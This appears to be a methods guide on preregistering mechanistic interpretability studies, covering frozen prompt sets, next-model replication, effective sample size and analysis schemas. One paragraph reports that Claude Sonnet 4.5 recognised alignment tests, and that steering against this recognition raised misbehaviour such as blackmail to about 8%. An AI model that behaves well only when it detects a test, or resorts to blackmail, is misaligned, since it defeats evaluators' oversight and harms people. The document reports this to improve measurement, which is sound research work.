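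The change came partly from experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and for the first half of the year it mainly improved how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he doesn't think he learned much in those months. The team learned more when it tried to use the autoencoders. For example, it had predicted that probes built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

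For open-ended projects, the team recommends exploring freely for a period set in advance, then looking for a proxy task that would validate the findings. If researchers can't find one, they should usually move on. The team's own target for exploration is two weeks, though it expects the best length to vary. In one project, researchers noticed features that seemed to activate when a model recognised the person or thing in a question. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it lacked the information, or refuse a question it could have answered.

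The team allows researchers to choose the proxy task after they have their findings, so a researcher could try ten tasks and report only the one that worked. But the team also accepts a simple prediction of the form "intervention X will have effect Y" as validation. Researchers could preregister such a prediction in minutes before running the intervention, which would fit the team's approach well.

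One of the team's examples shows where a freeze would help. Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in their alignment tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. Steering against this recognition raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. The post warns against optimising for that rate, so that it stays a clean measurement. Researchers could tune it through their choice of steering vector, because many vectors stop the model from mentioning the test without leading it to blackmail anyone. A researcher who picked the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would learn little from the rate. It would be safer to choose the vector by how well it suppresses the recognition, freeze it, and only then measure misbehaviour.

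The team also objects that models as small as GPT-2 small are so far from current systems that findings about them may be quirks. Preregistration can't resolve this, because a registered test on GPT-2 small can show that a finding about that model is real, but not that it matters for larger models.

### Trials in machine learning

Machine learning has tried preregistration on a small scale. In 2020 and 2021, workshops at NeurIPS reviewed proposals before researchers ran the experiments. The participants were volunteers, so the workshops showed that the format is workable but not that it makes findings more reliable.

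*Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for preregistering language research and offers questions for different kinds of study. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents both sides, including concerns that preregistration might push the field towards confirmatory work, discourage risk-taking, and encourage researchers to stake public claims to ideas before doing the work.

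An early informal example in interpretability dates from 2023, when Alex Turner and his collaborators were studying a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so the network might have learned to seek the cheese, the corner or some mixture. The team members recorded their predictions throughout the project, and before publishing their results they invited readers to do the same. For example, they asked how likely it was that patching activations could halve how often the network reached the cheese while reducing how often it reached the corner by no more than 25%. They promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

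Asking for probabilities is informative because being wrong at 99% confidence reveals a much worse misunderstanding than being wrong at 55%. But the team published the questions after finishing its first phase of experiments, so the readers' answers tested how surprising the findings were and did not limit how the team analysed its data.

More recent studies have registered predictions formally and published the failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps through its training, committed every confirmatory prediction to version control before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read them. It marked each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counted unscoreable predictions as passes. It also named in advance the results that would refute a group of predictions, and two of the seven that applied occurred. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026),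 which compares the internal representations of language and vision models, likewise lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome.

### When anyone can run the experiment first

In most sciences, preregistration works because the data don't exist when the plan is written. With an open-weight model, anyone can run the experiment first and then write a plan that predicts the result. A timestamp therefore proves that the plan existed on that date, but not that it came before the experiment.

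Running an experiment before registering the plan can cost very little. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a preregistered study of reasoning in public language models that used less than five dollars of computing in total. The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that there is little point in preregistering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search through many versions without anyone noticing. She is right about the need, but researchers can do this just as easily before registering as after. Her template asks them to confirm that they haven't started collecting data, though she acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie.

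Researchers who reanalyse existing datasets have the same problem. Peer Community In Registered Reports, a platform that reviews study plans, grades the plans on a six-level scale by how much of the data the authors could have seen. Binney and colleagues reproduce the scale, which applies fairly well to circuit research.

| Level | Position of the authors | Equivalent in a circuit study |
|---|---|---|
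| 6 | The data don't exist | Nobody has trained the model |
| 5 | The data exist, but the authors can't get them | The developer hasn't released the weights |
| 4 | They could get the data but haven't | The weights are public, but they haven't run the test prompts |
| 3 | They have the data but haven't looked | They have saved the activations without examining them |
| 2 | They have seen some of the data, but not enough to answer the question | They know how accurately the model does the task |
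| 1 | They have seen the key data but haven't run the planned analysis | They have seen patching scores but haven't run the registered test |

At levels 2 and 1, the platform asks for extra protection, such as a stricter significance threshold, an analyst who doesn't know the hypothesis, or a multiverse analysis. The chain-of-thought study would be around level 2. According to its registration, the researchers had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks, but hadn't yet broken the results down as their hypotheses required.

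A study of a public model can't get above level 4 unless the researcher lacks access to something else the study needs, such as the test prompts. Registration at that level still stops an honest researcher from misremembering what they predicted, and it makes later changes to the plan visible. But readers have to trust the researcher's claim that the test came after the plan.

### Registering for the next model

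Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to reduce this reliance on trust. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, then registers the complete procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory test uses the first eligible model released afterwards. Since the researcher can't run that model when registering, they can't tune the experiment to it.

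To see whether this works, they used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model labels 100 peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before powerful chatbots were widely available, so none should be AI-written. In the other, a model reads two consecutive days of a person's food diary and decides which had fewer calories. No intervention took place between the days, so the later day should have fewer calories about half the time.

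They ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using 11 configurations that varied the prompt wording, the examples, the sampling settings and the number of items per prompt. A configuration "hacked" a model if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. They then checked whether the same configuration also hacked the next model to come out:

mitigation rate = hacks that fail on the next model / hacks that have a next model to test

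For example, one prompt described AI detection as promising and told the model how to settle unclear cases. With this prompt, GPT 5.4 labeled 4% of the reviews as AI. The next model, Grok 4.20, labeled 2%, which was below the threshold, so the protocol would have blocked the prompt.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% | 50% |
| Rate that counts as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
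| Hacks with a next model | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Blocked in the preregistered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

The last row comes from following their own advice. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

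The threshold for food diaries is so low that many of these hacks could be luck that would have failed to repeat on any model. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues set the threshold low on purpose, to catch small manipulations. A conventional test at the 5% level would require 59%.

In the food diary task, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration were hacks. Of the configurations that had hacked one model, 27% also hacked the next, so reusing one gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage. For peer reviews, the figures were about 12% and 26%, so reusing a successful hack roughly doubled the chance of hacking the next model. For instance, putting ten reviews in one prompt hacked three models in a row.

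Thomas and colleagues also tested the protocol under conditions that made cheating easier. It still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researcher registered the configuration with the largest false effect, or the one that had worked most often so far. With models from only one company, it blocked at least 50%, though from few cases. It didn't hide real effects either. When they resampled the food diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, the next model detected the difference about as often as a rerun on the same model did.

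A test on a newer model still needs a plan fixed in advance. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that hacked them, and a researcher free to search configurations would have found it. A researcher could also register many plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. Registries make this harder by flagging near-duplicates or eventually making plans public, but they don't rule it out.

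### From prompts to circuits

Thomas and colleagues tested prompts and settings on models they could only reach through an API, and didn't look inside any of them. An interpretability researcher who copies their protocol can reuse the prompts unchanged on a new model, but has to find the relevant parts again in each model. A claim about a particular head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has no meaning in a network with different layers and heads.

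Researchers can freeze the search procedure and the criteria for passing. For example, they might register a plan to run edge attribution patching on 500 IOI prompts and keep the top 2% of edges. The claim would pass if the resulting circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.8 on 500 other prompts and beat at least 95 of 100 random circuits of the same size.

The random circuits are essential because the protocol protects only against tuning to a particular model, not against a method that gives the same misleading answer on every model. The tie-breaking rule that made circuits from different models look alike in Sheng and Fu's study would do the same on the next model, and the false finding would pass. Hacks in the prompt experiments mostly failed to carry over because models react differently to wording. Faults in analysis code may carry over much more often, but nobody seems to have measured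 this.

A failure would also be hard to interpret. The new model might do the task in a different way, or it might do it the same way and the frozen search might miss it. It might also not do the task at all, so researchers should register a minimum accuracy and what they will do if the model falls short. Thomas and colleagues used a similar rule, discarding any model if more than half of its outputs were invalid.

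The wait for an eligible model is also likely to be longer than in their study, where the median was about ten days. They could use any general-purpose chat model from four large companies, whereas circuit research needs access to the weights. The eligibility rule should also exclude models merely fine-tuned from one the researcher already knows, because they would be a weak test.

Researchers who work with small models can train new ones instead. *Natural Ungrokking* set aside three random seeds before training anything with them, then trained models from these seeds with the same settings as before. It reports that the results have never been evaluated, inspected or plotted, and reserves the models for a later registered replication. This avoids the wait, and the new models have the same architecture, so the search procedure should run without changes. But readers still have to trust that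 nobody looked, and a pass would show only that the finding holds for that training recipe.

In either case, the test supports a general claim, such as "this procedure finds a faithful IOI circuit in models of this kind", but provides much less evidence about the original circuit in GPT-2 small. Mahale's planned replication uses Pythia-160m, which is already public, so the registration gives level 4 protection at best. The replication would still test whether the result holds in another model family.

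### When to freeze

A sensible rule is to explore freely, label the results as exploratory, and freeze the plan just before the test on which the claim will rest. For the IOI task, a researcher would look for heads, try different ablations and discover the backup heads without registering a plan. They would then register what the finished account predicts for prompts they haven't run, along with a record of everything they have already seen.

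Which test to freeze depends on the claim. If the claim is about language models in general, the next eligible model is a good test. A company that documents how its current system makes decisions has to test that system, but it could ask an outside party to write the test prompts and withhold them until the plan is filed. The company would have the weights all along but couldn't run the test early, which is roughly the protection of level 5.

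## Choosing and freezing the prompts and the models

A registered prediction such as "the IOI circuit will reach a faithfulness of 0.8" doesn't specify the sentences or the exact model, and either could change the result. A researcher who chooses them after seeing scores can tune them as easily as the metric. It is best to follow a fixed order of steps when preparing the prompts, because each step can narrow what the study can claim.

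### From a population to matched pairs

The researcher first writes down the population of inputs the claim covers. For IOI, this might be "English text that names two people, repeats one of the names, and continues with the other". A looser description, such as "sentences with an indirect object", would also cover sentences with pronouns or three people, which the usual prompts don't include.

The next step is to write several families of templates that vary in the same ways as the population, for example in the opening words, the verb and the order of the names. Filling one template with a thousand pairs of names gives a thousand prompts but only one sentence structure. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt, using 15 wordings and both name orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell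 into two groups according to whether the answer came before or after the repeated name, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording. Templates that cover the variation that matters for one model may therefore miss what matters for another.

Each prompt then needs a counterfactual version to serve as the corrupted prompt in patching. The two should differ only in the thing under study. In the copying task that Bayat Makou used, the model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and should produce the sixth. The corrupted version replaces the repeated five with random words of similar frequency and changes nothing else.

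Two prompts that look well matched can still tokenise differently. They need the same number of tokens, or the researcher will patch an activation into the wrong word. For a logit difference, each answer should also be a single token, usually including the space before it. These checks remove some inputs. Bayat Makou kept only whole lowercase words in unaccented letters, which left 97 words in the rarest frequency band, too few for the main analysis. With IOI, the single-token rule excludes many uncommon names, so the researcher should limit the stated population to names that the tokeniser encodes as one token.

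Two finished records might look like this:

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ioi-t03-0017 | ioi-t16-0004 |
| Template | t03, answer named first | t16, answer named second |
| Clean text | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | After Tom and Sarah left the office, Tom handed a key to |
| Corrupted text | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | After Tom and Sarah left the office, Sarah handed a key to |
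| Answer tokens (clean / corrupted) | " Mary" / " John" | " Sarah" / " Tom" |
| Split | discovery | held-out |

### Splitting, filtering and freezing

The two records differ in both template and names, and researchers should split the prompts into discovery and held-out sets by template. If the same template appears in both sets with different names, the held-out test shows only that the circuit works on new names. With 20 templates, a researcher might randomly assign 14 to the discovery set and 6 to the held-out set, making sure that each set includes both name orders.

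A test that changes only the examples can be much easier than one that also changes the tasks and templates. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained models to respond consistently to different phrasings, then tested them on new examples in familiar templates and on new tasks with new templates. One training method performed about as well as a rival on the first test but was markedly less stable on the second. The tasks and templates changed together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the templates.

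Settings such as the cutoff for keeping an edge need their own data. Bayat Makou split each set of 1,500 prompts into 70% for discovery, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and chose the cutoff without using the test portion.

The researcher also has to decide whether to keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Franco and colleagues did, which makes sense because the circuit is meant to explain how the model gets the right answer. But the filter changes the population to "prompts this model gets right", which will differ between models. It also removes the model's errors, which a good account of the mechanism should help to predict. The researcher must define "correct" too, since ranking Mary above John is easier than ranking Mary above every other token. The safest approach is to freeze the full set together with the filter rule, report results with and without the filter,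 and state how many prompts it removed from each template.

To freeze the set, the researcher saves the records, the script that generated them, its random seed and the filter rule, then puts a hash of these files in the registration. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, also recommends recording the decoding settings, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores.

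### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the registered test counts a held-out template as a success if the circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.8 on it, and 13 of 14 templates succeed. The observed success rate is 93%, but 14 templates are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The textbook interval for a proportion runs from 79% to 106%, even though a proportion can't exceed 100%, and it would shrink to zero width if all 14 templates succeeded.

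Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are usually too narrow for small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 13/14, n = 14 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval is (1.066 ± 0.192) / 1.274, or about 69% to 99%. So the circuit could plausibly fail on almost a third of such templates.

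This calculation treats the 14 templates as independent. Prompts from the same template are not, because a model that finds one of them easy will probably find the others easy too. Suppose each prompt's score has variance σ² and any two prompts from the same template have correlation ρ. The average over one template's m prompts then has variance

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

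The first term in the brackets comes from the individual prompts, and the second from the m(m − 1) ways to pair a prompt with another. Averaging over k independent templates divides the variance by k. With n = km prompts in total, that leaves σ²/n, the variance for independent prompts, multiplied by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

For 400 prompts from 20 templates with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 400 prompts therefore carry as much information as 400 / 6.7, or about 60, independent ones. Spreading them over more templates would greatly increase this effective sample size.

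| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 12.7 | 31 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.7 | 60 |
| 40 | 10 | 3.7 | 108 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.9 | 211 |

Adding prompts to the same 20 templates soon stops helping, because the effective size can't exceed k/ρ, which is 20 / 0.3, or about 67. For the six held-out templates above, the limit is 20. A researcher who wants the equivalent of 100 independent held-out prompts could write 44 templates and fill each one five times.

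Real studies can lose this much of their effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert rules and estimated an effective sample size of about 130. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.9 between questions from the same rule.

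The correlation is the share of total variance that lies between templates, so a researcher can estimate it from the discovery set. If templates have different numbers of prompts, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using the average number for m. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can compute standard errors that allow for clustering.

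*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent yes-or-no outcomes gives only a rough approximation. Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors corrected for clustering gave unreliable intervals in small samples. With only six held-out templates, it's more informative to report the score for each one. For a quantity that isn't a simple average, such as the overlap between two circuits, the researcher can resample whole templates instead of individual prompts. None of these calculations corrects for templates that resemble each other because the same person wrote them all.

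### When different inputs give different circuits

Bayat Makou warns against reading different circuits as different mechanisms, based on an experiment that varied only how common the words in the copying task were. The experiment used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three samples of prompts for each, on five Pythia models, and produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed by band, but in the largest model, a new sample of similar prompts changed the circuit almost as much as a new band did. Two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Edges that seemed specific to one band also improved accuracy on the other bands, by 81% to 97% as much as on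 their own band.

This is good evidence that the bands share a mechanism, partly because the method can detect differences in mechanism. Bayat Makou also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules used different components, and could distinguish them with the same tests. The tests did not cover specialisation by token position or within a component.

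The choice of discovery prompts still affected the scores. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou attributes the gap to circuit size, since the circuits found on rarer words had more edges. A researcher who sampled only common words might have wrongly concluded that rare words need a separate mechanism.

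Larger changes to a prompt can expose a real fault in an explanation. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind, in which the researchers added sentences to IOI prompts so that both names appeared more than once. One variant adds "Mary was happy" after the trip to the store and before John gives the drink. The procedure "drop the name that appears twice" then gives no answer, yet GPT-2 small still preferred Mary about 89% of the time. The researchers then ran the original IOI circuit on 200 prompts of each type.

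| Prompts | Logit difference, model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Answer named twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Answer named three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, which Nainani and colleagues traced to the ablation. Only one path in the circuit leads from the words to the heads that detect repetition, and it starts at the second "John". With every other path switched off, those heads could detect the repetition of "John" but not of "Mary", so the ablation steered the circuit to the right answer. Ordinary IOI prompts could not have revealed this, because they repeat only one name.

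When the researchers searched for new circuits on the two variants, they found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% of the edges overlapping. The list of heads therefore generalized better than the description of what they do. Franco and colleagues found something similar with name order. One Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small took part in both groups of circuits but received different signals in each.

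This evidence supports splitting by template, even though the prompt variant accounted for almost none of the disagreement in Mahale's grid. A study that varies only the names could miss both the flaw Nainani and colleagues found and the difference Franco and colleagues describe.

### Prompt format

Formatting that looks irrelevant can also change a model's measured performance. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) tried 320 formats on 53 tasks. For LLaMA-2-70B, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 17 percentage points, and the largest was 88. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6 and the largest was 56.

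More recent work suggests that the scoring causes much of this. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) compared five ways of wrapping the same questions. The average gap between the best and worst wrapper was 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B but 76 for Phi-4. When the wrapper asked for JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually added formatting marks that the instructions ruled out. The scoring code could parse only 2.8% of its answers and marked the rest wrong.

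In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced rigid scoring with a language model used to judge whether each answer had the correct meaning. On one benchmark, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across 12 templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. When people graded a sample of answers, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of questions, but the wording still changed the verdict on the other 27%.

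Averages can hide these differences. Sadrieh found that 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, meaning that a template that helped on one example hurt on another. Sadrieh scored answers by how much their text overlapped with a reference, so some of this variation may come from the scoring.

A circuit study usually reads logits directly, which avoids unreadable answers, but comparing logits doesn't guarantee a stable result. One of the rigid methods that Hua and colleagues criticise compares the probabilities of the listed answers. Sadrieh, by contrast, found that ranking a fixed list of answers made templates look more alike. The logit difference in IOI also compares a fixed pair of answers, so it could overstate or understate the effect of format. Also reporting the correct name's probability among all tokens would show when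 the model is about to write something else entirely. The frozen file should store each prompt exactly as the model receives it, including spaces, line breaks and any instructions around the sentence.

### Which model, exactly

The name "Pythia-160M" covers many models. The developers released versions that differ in random seed and in the form of the training data, and they saved each version at many points in training. A registration should give the repository and revision, the training step, the seed, the tokeniser, and a hash of the weights file.

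It should also give the numerical precision. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding changes the activations. The LLaMA-2-70B results above come from a 4-bit version. A small change may hardly affect average accuracy but can still change which edges circuit discovery keeps, because the method keeps or drops each edge at a cutoff. Researchers should use the same precision for discovery and testing, and should test the quantised version if that is what a company deploys.

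The model also has to be able to do the task. Bayat Makou used Pythia models trained on the standard data because the ones trained on deduplicated data did worse at copying in early tests. This is reasonable, but the study should report it, because the finding then applies to models selected for copying well. Even so, the smallest model completed only 30% to 67% of the sequences correctly, and several of its results differed from the other models' results.

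Adding more models doesn't help if the analysis pools them carelessly. Across Bayat Makou's five models, the size of a circuit had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of its edges common to all conditions, but the correlation within each model averaged 0.01. The pooled figure reflected differences between the models, so researchers should analyse each model separately before combining the results.

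### When to expect the same finding in another model

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that "the same circuit" can mean several things and proposes five ways a finding might carry over. The Name Mover Heads can illustrate them.

| Kind of match | What a researcher might predict for another model |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some heads copy the name that appears once |
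| Positional | These heads are in the last third of the layers |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | They depend on earlier heads that suppress the repeated name |
| Configurational | Their weights have a similar geometric structure |

Trott tested two of these, position and development, on heads that attend to the previous token. The study followed nine random seeds of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, through training. In all four sizes, this kind of attention tended to emerge after about 1,000 steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The heads' positions varied considerably more than the timing. A head's number within its layer need not match across seeds, because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary.

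So a prediction about when a component appears may be safer than one about where it is, at least among models with the same design and training data. But the evidence covers a very simple behaviour, and IOI may be less regular. Trott also measured where the heads attend, not what their output does. Trott expects mechanisms that directly help to predict the next token, such as finding an earlier copy of the current word, to carry over most widely.

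Researchers should name the kind of match in the registration. Otherwise they have five chances to declare success. For example, if no head in the new model copies the name, they can still point to something in a similar layer.

### How a frozen set fails

Freezing a prompt set preserves its faults. If the set is too narrow, as the ordinary IOI prompts were, every rerun will repeat the same misleading result. One precaution is to freeze a second, smaller set of prompts just outside the stated population, such as prompts that repeat both names, and report the results separately. A failure on the second set helps show where the claim stops holding, but isn't evidence against the claim within its stated population.

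Held-out prompts can also leak into development. A researcher who sees that the circuit fails on template 16 and then adjusts the cutoff has turned template 16 into discovery data. Leaks into training data are harder to notice. The IOI templates have been public since 2022, so later models may have trained on them and might reproduce a memorized sentence instead of computing the answer. Comparing a model's performance on the published sentences and on newly written ones gives a rough check.

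Then there are plain mistakes, such as a name that splits into two tokens or a corrupted prompt with the wrong answer recorded. These rules, set before the freeze, keep a correction from becoming a way to improve the result:

- Never edit a frozen file. Issue a new version with its own hash and a note of what changed.
- Remove items only for faults in the text, tokens or recorded answer, never because of the model's score.
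- Remove both halves of a faulty pair. If the template is at fault, remove every prompt made from it.
- Take replacements in order from a reserve list frozen at the same time as the main set.
- If anyone has already seen results, report both versions and label the original as the registered one.

Errors can also enter at registration. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (Cochran, 2026) tests how an AI agent finds answers in a knowledge base. Cochran locked a plan for 960 runs but accidentally uploaded to the registry an older draft that specified 1,440. The registry doesn't allow later uploads, so Cochran posted the locked plan on the project's main page and listed the differences in the paper. That was the right response, but the registry's timestamp covers the draft, not the plan the study followed. Downloading the registered file and comparing its hash with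 the intended file's would take a minute and reveal the mistake.

### Withholding the test items

Publishing held-out prompts early lets everyone inspect them, but also lets researchers tune their methods to them and developers train models on them. A researcher can instead publish only a hash of the prompt file, which commits the researcher to that file without revealing it. Anyone who later receives the file can check it against the hash.

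Cochran did this for 40 questions and their reference answers, which contained internal material. Cochran registered the hash of the question set before the main runs and hashed the reference answers before grading. The knowledge base also stayed private, in fixed versions with identical page text.

A matching hash doesn't show that the items are good. As long as the file stays private, outsiders can't tell whether the questions are fair or the answers correct, and they can't check the hash either. Cochran had a lasting reason to keep the items secret, but researchers running a circuit study usually don't, so they should release the prompts once the test is over. If they also plan to test future models, they can prepare several batches of prompts, publish all the hashes at the start, and release one batch after each test.

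IOI prompts are built from templates and short lists of names, so an outsider who guessed a template could generate every possible prompt, hash each one and look for matches. The researcher can prevent this by hashing the whole file together with a long random string, and publishing the string with the prompts.

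## Writing the analysis plan and locking it

A researcher who has frozen the prompts and the model can still decide afterwards what to measure and what to call a success. The researcher settles both in the analysis schema. A colleague can check a draft by applying it to invented results. If the colleague can't reach a verdict without asking a question, the schema is missing a field.

### The fields

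The schema starts with the claim and its scope, in one sentence that names the model, the circuit and the kind of text. The measurement comes next, as a formula that shows whether to average before dividing. Zhu (2026) gives a detailed example in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a study of what goes wrong when researchers merge two fine-tuned models by adding up their weight changes. The frozen plan divided one average by another and took the denominator from the unaltered model, so an intervention could change the score only through the numerator. Zhu also planned a check on rounding error. Recomputing one quantity at higher precision shrank it to between 14% and 23% of its first value, so most of the original measurement was noise.

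The intervention field covers choices such as what to ablate, at which positions, and what to replace it with. These choices greatly changed the IOI circuit's score in the 2024 study of faithfulness metrics.

Baselines need as much care as the main measurement. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, tested ways to improve a model's answers without changing its weights. On one benchmark, an automatic search for better prompts raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 34 percentage points over a plain setting. The two best results were 54.0% and 54.5%, but giving the same answer to every question would have scored 53.9%. Comparing the new prompts only with the old ones would have made the search look like a large success. For circuits, a comparable baseline is a random circuit of the same size. Beating it rules out only a weak alternative, so if a rival account of the mechanism exists,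 the plan should include that as a baseline too.

The exclusion rules state which prompts or runs the researcher will drop, and what happens if the model can't do the task. The researcher also has to specify which number must meet the threshold. "Faithfulness of at least 0.8" could refer to the estimate or to the lower end of its confidence interval, which is much harder to get above 0.8. A threshold may also need an upper limit, because without one, the IOI circuit that outscored the full model in Nainani and colleagues' tests would have passed a threshold of 0.8.

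Researchers need to correct for multiple tests if they plan to report whichever claims pass. If they test three independent claims at the 5% level and all three are false, there is a 14% chance that at least one will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 1.67% here. If a single claim has to pass all of several tests, researchers don't need to correct, because each extra test makes it harder for the claim to pass.

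In the last field, the researcher writes the sentence they will publish for each possible outcome. If the sentence for failure is hard to write, the claim is probably too vague for any result to contradict it.

### A plan for one circuit claim

This example covers a claim about the IOI circuit. The numbers and shortened hashes are invented.

```yaml
claim: Circuit C accounts for IOI in GPT-2 small
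scope: two people, one name repeated, one-token names
model: {name: gpt2, weights_sha256: 4be1..., precision: float32}
circuit: {file: circuit.json, sha256: 9c07..., edges: 600}
prompts: {file: heldout.jsonl, sha256: e52a..., templates: 44, per_template: 5}
measurement:
  m: logit of correct name minus logit of wrong name
  score: (mean m(C) - mean m(none)) / (mean m(full) - mean m(none))
  interval: 95%, from 10000 resamples of whole templates
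intervention:
  ablate: every edge outside C, at every token position
  replace_with: mean over 500 discovery prompts
control:
  random_circuits: {number: 1000, edges: 600, seed: 17}
  p: (1 + random circuits scoring at least as close to 1 as C) / 1001
exclude: pairs with a token or answer fault, never for the model's answer
limits: {band: [0.8, 1.2], p_max: 0.05, min_accuracy: 0.90}
verdict:   # use the first line that applies
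  not_tested: accuracy below min_accuracy
  not_supported: p above p_max, or interval wholly outside band
  supported: interval wholly inside band
  inconclusive: anything else
publish:
  not_tested: "The model did not do the task well enough to test C."
  not_supported: "C failed our registered test as an account of IOI."
  supported: "C accounts for IOI on new templates of this kind."
  inconclusive: "The data do not settle whether C accounts for IOI."
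pilot_history: 6 ablation settings and 3 cutoffs, all on discovery prompts
```

Suppose the circuit scores 0.91, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.98, and three of the 1,000 random circuits come at least as close to 1. Then p is 4/1001, or 0.004, and the verdict is "supported". If the score were the same but the interval ran from 0.76 to 1.06, the verdict would be "inconclusive".

The number of random circuits limits how strict the test can be. With 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 1%. At the corrected level of 1.67%, the claim would fail if even one random circuit matched C. With 1,000, the claim would still pass if up to 15 matched it.

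The analysis script should read its limits from this file, so that the plan and the code can't drift apart.

### Pilot history and conditional steps

Vaccaro presented her template at ICML in 2026. She designed it for experiments that treat AI agents as participants, for example in economic games. It covers prompts and sampling settings rather than circuits, but several of its fields are also useful for testing interpretability claims.

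One is the pilot history in the last line of the example. Besides the number of prompts tried, Vaccaro asks which models the researcher used during development and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. She doesn't treat a long history as misconduct, because prompts usually need some development. The record depends on the researcher's memory and honesty, so a log that the code writes at every run would be better evidence.

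She also allows conditional steps if the researcher writes the condition in advance. Her example plan adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder items if it is above 90%. If a language model will grade the outputs, she asks researchers to fix its version and prompt, and to decide what to do if graders disagree. The same applies to claims about features, where language models often write and score the feature descriptions.

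To show how much freedom researchers have without such a plan, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She crossed nine models with three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gives

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

Her index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and positive if the estimate moves towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Across the specifications, the index ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could report a human-like effect, no effect or a reversed one. They could even choose three models from different companies whose results agreed, and present the agreement as a robustness check.

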